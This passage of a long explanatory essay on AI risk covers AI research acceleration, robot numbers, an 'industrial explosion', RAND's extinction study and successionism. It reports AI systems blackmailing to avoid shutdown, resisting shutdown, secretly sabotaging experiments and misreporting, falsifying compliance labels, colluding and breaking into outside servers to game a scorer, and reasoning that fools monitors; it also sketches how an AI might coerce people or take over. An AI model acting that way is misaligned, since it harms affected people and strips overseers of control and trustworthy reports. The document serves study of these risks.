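The missing number is how much more research a company gets done with a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure it. Anthropic could, for example, give some teams Claude Opus 4.8 and others Opus 4.7, which scores one point lower, and see whether the first group gets 15 percent more done. Research is so unpredictable that a 15 percent difference would be easy to miss. With models eight points apart, the loop would require the better one to triple a team's output, but the present estimate implies only a doubling. The trial would have to count finished improvements to AI systems rather than lines of code, which can increase without any such improvements.

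Companies would also need to publish how fast their software becomes more efficient and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Almost no data on this division are public now. Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors want governments to make companies report such spending, the pace of progress, the share of research that AI does and its role in high-stakes research decisions, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Ord would add the generation time, especially for the main stages of training.

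Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) propose a simpler warning sign in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own measure rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so it could pass half soon. But the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how strongly AI research speeds itself up. If AI did 90 percent of the research and people took as long as ever over the other 10 percent, that 10 percent would limit the overall speed.

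A government could use a good trial to find out whether the loop sustains itself with that year's models. How far the loop would then go depends on how quickly ideas become scarce and how short the rounds can get. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can establish this in advance.

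## Whether machines could manage without people

However fast AI research goes, machines could not outlast people until they could also run the physical economy that supplies their chips and electricity. An AI system that designs its own successor still needs people to repair the power lines to its data centre.

### What would have to run unaided

| Part of the economy | What people do there now | What happens if the work stops |
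|---|---|---|
| Power | Repair lines, supply fuel and balance the grid | Data centres shut down, apart from any with their own panels and batteries |
| Mines | Operate and maintain drills, diggers and smelters | Factories use up their stocks and then depend on scrap |
| Chip plants | Service delicate equipment and supply very pure chemicals | AI loses computing power as old chips fail |
| Transport | Drive lorries, crew ships and load cargo | Every other industry runs short of parts |
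| Repair | Find odd faults in awkward places | Everything above breaks down, and so do the robots |

A machine economy could be much smaller than ours, because it would need no restaurants, schools or hospitals. But some parts of it, such as chipmaking, would be hard to shrink. A chip plant can't be built at a thousandth of the usual size, and a full-sized one depends on a very large number of specialised suppliers.

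An AI that aimed to keep running would have a practical reason to keep people alive until machines could do all this work, even if it cared nothing for them. But it would need only some people, such as electricians and miners, and it could keep them working by threatening or deceiving them. Its dependence on people is therefore a reason to expect some of them to survive, but not to expect them to stay in charge.

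### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to a separate report by the federation (2026), and the largest group of these moves goods.

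Humanoid robots are far rarer, but they matter here because they could in principle take over jobs designed for people without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Nobody is sure how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments and its competitor Counterpoint counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. The counts may differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. The largest maker, Agibot, includes robots with a human-like head and torso on wheels, but its rival Unitree says those shouldn't count.

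Most of these robots are not doing factory work. Counterpoint found that 33.6 percent went into entertainment and 27 percent into research and collecting training data, while only 12.8 percent went into manufacturing, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). That is fewer than 3,000 factory humanoids in six months. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial applications" at over 70 percent of shipments, but it may be counting entertainment robots as commercial. Counterpoint's figures for entertainment, guiding visitors, manufacturing and logistics also add up to 70 percent.

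The number of humanoid robots is growing very fast from this small base. Counterpoint counted about 16,000 new humanoids in 2025 (Bug, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*) and expects more than 50,000 in 2026 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Smart Analytics Global expects around 60,000 in 2026 and half a million by 2030 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026).

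Even the higher forecast is far below the million robots a month that factories make in *AI 2027* by the end of 2028. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in all of 2029.

### Ten doublings

Growing from one million robots to one billion would take about ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubled every year and twenty if it doubled every two years. A billion robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about four billion people with 40-hour weeks, which is roughly the whole human workforce.

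The date of the billionth robot also depends on when the first million exist. If humanoid shipments grow at a steady rate from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, makers will have shipped a little over a million by the end of 2030. That date would then be about 2040 with yearly doublings, or 2050 with slower ones.

The number of industrial robots has doubled only roughly every seven years. At that pace, 5 million robots would take about 50 years to become a billion. Doubling every year or two would be much faster than robot makers have managed so far, and would require robots to do most of the work of making robots.

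### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three stages by which machines might come to manage without people. At first AI directs human workers, for example by talking an untrained person through wiring a machine. Hadshar and Davidson think this alone could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories can build copies of themselves about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines do the building. Hadshar and Davidson use biology as a guide to how fast this could go, since some living things double their numbers very quickly.

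Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought these estimates were too low. One asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible doubling time, and compared this to assuming that no robot could outrun a cheetah. Another relayed the researcher David Manheim's criticism that the estimate for the first stage assumes most workers are close to average. If the best workers are many times better, he argued, AI that brought everyone up to their level would achieve much more. The last stage is still the most speculative, because it depends on technology that nobody has built.

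*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concentrates on the robot factories. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that aluminium smelters use. Other tables list the equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. Binder replaces human labour with robots and chips, which are then treated as products like any other. He can then calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if all their output went into further expansion. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the method, calls this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to find it.

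In a simplified example with invented numbers, a machine economy owns equipment worth 100 and each year produces goods worth 80 beyond what it needs for materials and worn-out parts. If it turns all 80 into new equipment that starts work at once, its growth rate *g* is 0.8 a year. Its doubling time is then ln 2 / *g* = 0.69 / 0.8 years, or a little over ten months. If half of the 80 goes to people instead, doubling takes twice as long.

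| Case | Binder's doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | About a year |
| The same, allowing for construction time | Well under two years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | Four years for the first doubling, two for the next |

Real economies grow much more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Robots would remove the need for extra workers. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself after about six weeks of nonstop work. This excludes the cost of the AI that controls it, but Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

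The bottom row of the table matters most for the next decade. Ordinary factories would have to build the first robots, and they have few of the right machine tools. Binder thinks investors would bid against each other for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive at first and more people might work in factories. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but overall output would still take several years to double. The shortage of raw materials would matter less. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Oil would run short, and electricity would have to replace it.

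All of this starts from the day AI can do people's cognitive work. Binder says today's systems are not close to that. He assumes that any AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Moravec's old observation that chess is easier for machines than walking is a reason to doubt this, although today's robots, unlike earlier ones, can fold laundry and assemble boxes.

A more general objection comes from someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. They think Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables can show that there would be enough steel and power, but not whether the robots would work reliably or whether voters would allow them. On regulation, Binder argues that the profits would be enormous, so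 if one country banned the robots, another would build them. Plan A's treaty is meant to stop much the same competition.

### Growing fast while still needing people

Binder considers a case in which robots can do 19 out of every 20 tasks and people must still do the other one. Workers freed from the automated tasks could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that the last task would also have been automated by then.

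This is a good answer to the question of growth, but it doesn't show that machines could survive without people. An economy that had grown 20-fold and still needed people for one task in 20 would stop if the people died. If robots ran a chip plant but needed a human technician to realign one machine every month, the plant would close about a month after the last technician was gone, even if it were the most productive in the world.

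Input-output tables are poor at finding such weak points because they measure inputs in dollars, and a ten-dollar seal may be as indispensable as a ten-million-dollar machine. So output could double every year long before machines could manage without people, and the growth figures would not show how close machines were to that point.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction,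 because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and changes to the climate. It found that nuclear war might kill most people, but some would probably survive. Even if AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland unusable. The team also expected less ash in the air than after the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

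Disease was harder to rule out. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far above the minimum. The team thought that engineered pathogens could in theory come closer to 100 percent. But some communities would cut themselves off as the news spread, and the attacker would have to find and kill them separately. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

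Ordinary global warming also failed the test, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although its authors were unsure what AI would contribute to it. An attacker would have to run a huge industrial operation for a long time without anyone stopping it.

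RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the aim of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail without all four. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps by accident. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

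The last item on the list connects the RAND study to the question of robots. As people died, power stations and data centres would lose their staff, and the AI would fail before it could reach isolated survivors. So an AI would have to be nearly self-sufficient even to finish the killing, let alone benefit from it.

RAND examined each route to extinction mostly on its own, but acknowledges that an attacker might combine them. Survivors of one disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next. Both effects would make extinction easier to cause than the separate results suggest.

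### Disrupting, killing and carrying on

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the study asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI might need to kill only a tiny share of people to take control, and it could then kill the rest whenever and however it chose. The Observatory also says AI might achieve its goals through propaganda, or by hacking banks and paying people to work for it.

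The reply is right that an AI could take control without being able to kill everyone. But the Germans had an army to occupy the Netherlands, and they governed it with the help of Dutch officials. An AI with no robots would depend even more on people willing to obey it, which is a reason to expect it to rule people before it could manage without them.

Disrupting civilisation would require the least of an AI. It would need to damage power, communications or food supplies so badly that governments could not restore them, and people could help it throughout. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes exercises in which participants faced a "robot insurgency". The participants wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before any crisis. These measures could limit a disruption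 even if nobody understood the AI's motives.

Killing everyone takes much more, because the last few thousand people are the hardest to reach and hired helpers would be dying too. To carry on afterwards, machines would have to do everything in the table at the start of this section indefinitely and without help. An AI that cared about its own future would need this ability before it attacked. An indifferent AI, or a person who used AI to kill, would not need to wait, but if RAND's argument is right, such an attack would probably leave survivors.

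Expert opinion about one of these dangers is often poor evidence about the others. A year-long blackout caused by AI would do terrible harm, but data centres would also soon fail without a working grid.

### Who, if anyone, would intend it

Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort possible disasters by who means to kill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, a looser standard than RAND's. The taxonomy has five categories, and each case belongs to the first one that fits. A case counts as intentional if someone meant to kill some people, even if nobody meant to kill nearly everyone.

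| Who intends to kill | Story in the taxonomy | Do machines need to manage alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outnumber people, and farmland gives way to solar panels | Yes |
| States | Countries automate their armies, and preset responses to border violations escalate into world war | Partly, since the machines go on fighting as people die |
| Institutions | Robotics companies with their own mines and factories fight governments, and one releases a disease | Yes, to resist the governments |
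| Individuals | People who want humanity to end rehearse attacks in simulated worlds | No |
| AI | Two AI systems take power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then kill them | Yes |

In the last story, the AI systems act in the order that self-preservation would suggest. They win a war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors comfortable and entertained. They start killing the survivors only when their robots can run the economy, and people don't notice the change because they no longer have the power to investigate it.

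The first story is harder to reconcile with RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be deliberate. RAND drew that conclusion from three sudden or hidden attacks. Machines could slowly take over people's farmland without anyone having to hide anything, and this could continue for as long as it was profitable. But people would also have much longer to object. In the story they do object, but by then robots are already the majority of voters and workers.

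Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts, and their dates already look too early. In the first story, humanoid robots make up about 2 percent of the figures on the streets of big cities not long after 2027. A city of 5 million people would need about 100,000 of them, more than the world is likely to produce in 2026. The sorting of the stories into categories does not depend on the dates. Solving misalignment would directly address only the last category, since obedient systems could still fight their owners' wars.

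### Intelligence, hands and time

In September 2026, Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported that people in the AI industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. One objection to such claims is that intelligence is not the same as power, since even the cleverest prisoner can't think his way through a wall. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power rests on the same idea.

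The usual reply is that an AI with money or a convincing story could get people to open doors, sign contracts and assemble equipment. It might also find machines ready for use. RAND, in a paper on robotics, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. RAND also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. The reply is convincing about disruption and takeover, but it does little to explain how machines would manage once the people they relied on were dead.

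Another objection is that building and running laboratories and factories is harder than it looks on paper. Cells take time to grow, instructions leave out what experienced technicians know, and a large building site attracts attention. An AI could think a thousand times faster than a chemist and still have to wait overnight for a result. Most ways to avoid the wait, such as running many experiments at once, require more equipment and more people who might reveal the project.

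Binder answers part of this objection by arguing that skilled physical work does not require anything like a human hand. Amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. Machines lacked good control, he says, and AI could supply it. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI already in power would not need to hurry.

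These replies weaken the claim that machines could never manage alone, but they don't show that it could happen within a decade or two. Someone would still have to build the equipment, find out why it breaks and fix it repeatedly. A better test than the number of robots would be how long a mine, a chip plant and their power station could run with nobody on site and nobody sending spare parts.

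## Whether AI systems would turn against human control

An AI system that could run the world's mines, power stations and chip plants would still need a reason to displace people. Bostrom's argument that many goals would lead a system to seek power suggests it might have one, but finding out whether training produces such goals requires studying real systems. Since 2025 researchers have put models into staged situations where a model would benefit from disobeying, and in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations.

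The same attack could have different causes. A careless system continues its task and ignores the damage. A system that exploits its scoring pursues a high score instead of doing the task properly. A system with a lasting drive for power would seek control in one task after another and try to keep it afterwards. The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on such a drive, because Agent-4 has to behave well for months while it prepares a loyal successor.

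### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude worked for a fictional company and learned from its emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5pm. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown (Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, and The Jerusalem Post reports similar behaviour in models from other developers.

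The obvious objection is that the researchers' scenario read like a thriller. The emails gave Claude a threat, a deadline and leverage, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may have done what a character in such a story would do. Behavior with that cause could still harm a real supervisor, but it wouldn't show that Claude had a lasting wish to survive.

Anthropic has since changed its training and reports in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. In one set of training examples that helped, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. These examples are quite unlike the test, which suggests that the models learned something more general than "don't blackmail", though Anthropic may also have become better at training models to pass its own best-known test.

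*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures in 14 recent models. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini secretly altered the experiment so that nothing was removed, reported success, and disclosed the change only when the lead asked exactly what the run had used. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, and it did so once. Most of the 11 sometimes blocked the work without permission but told the team.

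In another experiment, Claude models judged whether a different model had obeyed its operator. The other model had disobeyed every time because it objected to mass surveillance or to experiments meant to distress AI systems. When Claude Mythos Preview was told that developers would use examples judged disobedient to train such refusals out of future models, it wrongly answered "compliant" in 86 percent of cases. When it was told that developers would instead train against examples judged compliant, the rate fell to 17 percent. Some Claude models gave the wrong answer even when they could decline to answer.

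Of the behaviors in these experiments, this is the closest to Agent-4's interest in its successor, because the model falsified a record to influence later models. But it was protecting a moral objection rather than its own power, and Lynch and colleagues had picked cases that Claude models tend to care about. With a stricter definition of "compliant", Mythos Preview's error rate dropped to 7 percent, mostly because it stopped answering.

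Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to suit particular models. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, the output also mentioned that the model might be in a test.

Obedience also caused problems. In one scenario, a founder hid a payment to himself from investors, and DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records for him in all 20 runs. A system this obedient would not rebel, but it might help someone seize power.

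### Will a model let people switch it off?

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 models a series of simple problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it then got around the shutdown and carried on. Resistance varied greatly between models over more than 100,000 trials, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

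Whether models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the user told them to allow it, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 percent of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Oddly, models obeyed less often when the same instruction came in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules. Some models resisted in up to 97 percent of trials even when explicitly told not to.

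Thorstad argues that these results provide little evidence about catastrophe. The models had a job to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered, and nobody would have been harmed if they had kept going. Researchers at Google DeepMind got three leading models to comply every time by explaining how to shut down. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, reproduced the resistance in OpenAI's o4-mini, then removed it in all of 100 further runs by giving clearer instructions. These findings fit carelessness much better than a wish to survive. Still, an off switch is unreliable if it works only when the operator words the request well, especially in an emergency.

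A newer result is harder to explain by an unfinished task. Researchers at two Californian universities gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would shut down another AI system. All seven acted to protect the other system, in ways that included deception and disabling the shutdown, according to Fortune (2026). The models had nothing obvious to gain. They may have learned loyalty to colleagues from human writing, or treated the situation as a story, but the evidence is a working paper on a staged scenario, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

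### When models know it is a test

In 2025, Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study covert behaviour, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, or doing badly on purpose. They trained two OpenAI models to consult written rules against deception before acting. Across many test situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also noticed more often that they were being tested, which made them behave better, so some of the improvement may vanish in real use. Lynch and colleagues cite later work by the two organisations on this problem.

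The UK AI Security Institute tests both whether a model sabotages safety research and whether it can tell the test from real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage that research.

A contrived test can make a model look worse than it is if the scenario is melodramatic, or better than it is if the model recognizes the test. The incidents of 2026 are valuable evidence because they caused real damage.

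### The July break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They got into its servers and obtained some private data.

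METR found that most of the agents wanted to learn how their test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers, but they could already produce the right answers by cheating. They had read that the program would also check how they got them. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, although an AI system did this count and METR had no time to check it closely. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so they gained nothing by breaking into another company.

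Most of this happened because the agents were exploiting the scoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Many of these tasks may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, and that the training reinforced it.

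The agents knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. Two-thirds of the same 100 agents also aimed to get passwords or access that might be useful in general, and about a fifth aimed to help their peers. Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. A few refused to join the attack, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access because it considered the plan manipulative. But METR found no agent that tried to warn a human, and at most six that considered it.

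This looks uncomfortably like Agent-4, whose copies don't mind being switched off but whose collective protects itself. The difference is that, as far as METR could tell, the group's goal was to pass the test. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, but the agents meant these to deceive the scorer and seldom reasoned about deceiving people.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI systems to read most of the transcripts. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The period they covered ended on 13 July, and over the next six days agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

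### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three similar cases on 30 July and later found a fourth. In each, a company that builds tests for Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a credential leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it identified them as real, although in most reruns it kept going. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abort its task.

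Anthropic first said that the models had apparently believed the targets were part of the simulation, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. Mythos 5 kept writing that nothing was real, but when researchers reran it with stronger signs that the internet was genuine, it carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies given the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to read it correctly. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task can distort how evidence is interpreted.

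These incidents are cases of carelessness. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but METR has agreed to examine the incidents independently. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, and Anthropic has not yet assessed that incident.

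METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder. Lynch and colleagues describe a case outside testing, in which an agent offered a change to a public software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

### Which explanation fits

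| Case | Best explanation | Sign of a lasting wish for power? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blackmail | Unclear | Possible, but the story invited it and newer Claude models don't do it |
| Resisting shutdown | Carelessness | Little, since clear instructions mostly end it |
| Protecting another AI, or falsifying labels | Values the model holds apart from its task | Some, because the models acted for the sake of other models |
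| Hugging Face | Exploitation of the scoring | Some, because agents collected access for general use |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Carelessness | None found |
| Attack on the volunteer | Carelessness | None needed to explain it |

No case establishes that AI systems have the motive a rapid takeover would require. But the explanations overlap more than the table suggests. If access and allies help an agent score well on many tasks, training may teach it to seek them whatever the task is. Such a system would behave as if it wanted power, even if the habit began as a way to score well.

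A careless AI system could do serious harm without seeking power. An agent in charge of a power grid, for example, could cause a disaster while trying to meet a target. But it would be unlikely to plan for what came afterwards, so people would have a better chance of regaining control than they would against a system that sought power.

### Reasons to be less worried

Developers rate the present danger as low. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it questioned several of the supporting claims and suspected that similar misbehaviour had gone undetected. Anthropic confirmed this suspicion in August, when it discovered the January incident with an early version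 of Opus 4.6. The rating may still be correct, since the incident was far from a catastrophe, but Anthropic and METR made their assessments without knowing about the model's worst misbehaviour.

There are also signs of progress. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that extra alignment training reduces biased reasoning. It also searched 481 million transcripts for further break-ins and found none as bad as the four it already knew about. OpenAI reports that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. The July agents had run without them.

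Tests can catch a problem in time, as OpenAI's did before the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 did not reveal behaviour as serious as what followed, because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### How long people can read the reasoning

Much of this reassurance depends on today's models writing out their reasoning. OpenAI says its monitors, which read that reasoning, would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the monitors weren't running during those tests. OpenAI now requires them whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

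The written reasoning is not always a faithful record. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted that everything was simulated, and the monitor also accepted this. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The July agents falsified their actions but did not disguise their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it. Later models may learn from published accounts of the incident that people do look. Companies could also replace written reasoning with the unreadable "neuralese" described in *AI 2027* if it made their models more capable.

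Better security would help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that it will not by itself prevent containment failures as agents improve.

### What would change minds

People who see only clumsiness in these cases would have reason to reconsider if an agent gathered access it needed for neither its task nor its score, and kept it after the task was over. It would be worse still if agents deliberately deceived human investigators, or if separate models turned out to share a hidden aim. To fix the problem, OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents, which will help test whether the scoring was to blame. If it was, break-ins should become rare even on impossible tasks, and that explanation will look much weaker if agents go on collecting passwords anyway.

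People who expect AI systems to seek power should worry less if harmful behaviour in situations that models believe are real keeps falling as the models become more capable. Anthropic's drop from 80 to 30 percent doesn't show this, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, particularly if outsiders chose what to search for. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. When it investigated the July attack, it could not run the model mainly responsible.

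## Whether replacement would be a loss, and how the outcomes are weighed

Some people who expect machines to replace humanity would welcome it, a view their critics call successionism. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in an argument about whether AI was a threat to people. If the successionists are right, an AI takeover would not necessarily be terrible, and it would depend on which AI took over.

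### The case for machine successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children". He was less alarmed than many people because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Kulveit, 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). Parents expect their children to run the world after them, and most don't see this as a defeat.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), thinks that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation can speak for all of humanity and decide how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

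Sutton thinks people should be proud of creating their successors. Living things reproduce without understanding themselves, so a couple can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, and their AIs could design further AIs. He ranks this shift from reproduction to design with the appearance of stars, planets and life. In the abstract of a talk he gave at UCLA in February 2026, he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

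Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor" that would be smarter and more capable than all of humanity, better at surviving and, as a result, worth more morally, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. His podcast series on which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future includes *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*.

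In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants", not competing aliens. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones, so he considers fighting them an evolutionary mistake.

These writers combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that succession is inevitable, that the successors' lives could be more valuable than ours, and that preferring humans is mere partiality.

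### Whether anyone could stop it

Even if Sutton's four steps are all correct, succession could take 30 years or 3,000. He also accepts that some of the possible outcomes are bad. If succession is inevitable, people may still want to delay it and influence how it happens, as they do with their own deaths.

The steps are open to doubt. Two governments that controlled most of the world's chips might be able to limit AI without representing all of humanity, as in Plan A, though perhaps not forever. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the last step because they think people can keep control of very capable machines.

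Kulveit distrusts claims about destiny because every genocidal ideology has claimed to know where history was going. One of his examples is an essay in which the founders of Mechanize write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Mechanize's business is automation, so its founders have an obvious reason to think so. The belief could also become self-fulfilling if every developer who held it sped up.

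### Whether the successors' lives would be worth more

There may be nothing special about brains made of cells. If a machine could feel joy, its joy would presumably count morally, and a civilisation of machines could be larger, longer-lived and happier than ours. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but even he says it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally.

Nobody knows whether any machine has experiences, and intelligence alone doesn't settle the question. Faggella's definition seems to assume that moral value follows from capability. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a supremely capable system might care only about paper clips. If it also felt nothing, a galaxy full of its factories might contain nothing of value to anyone.

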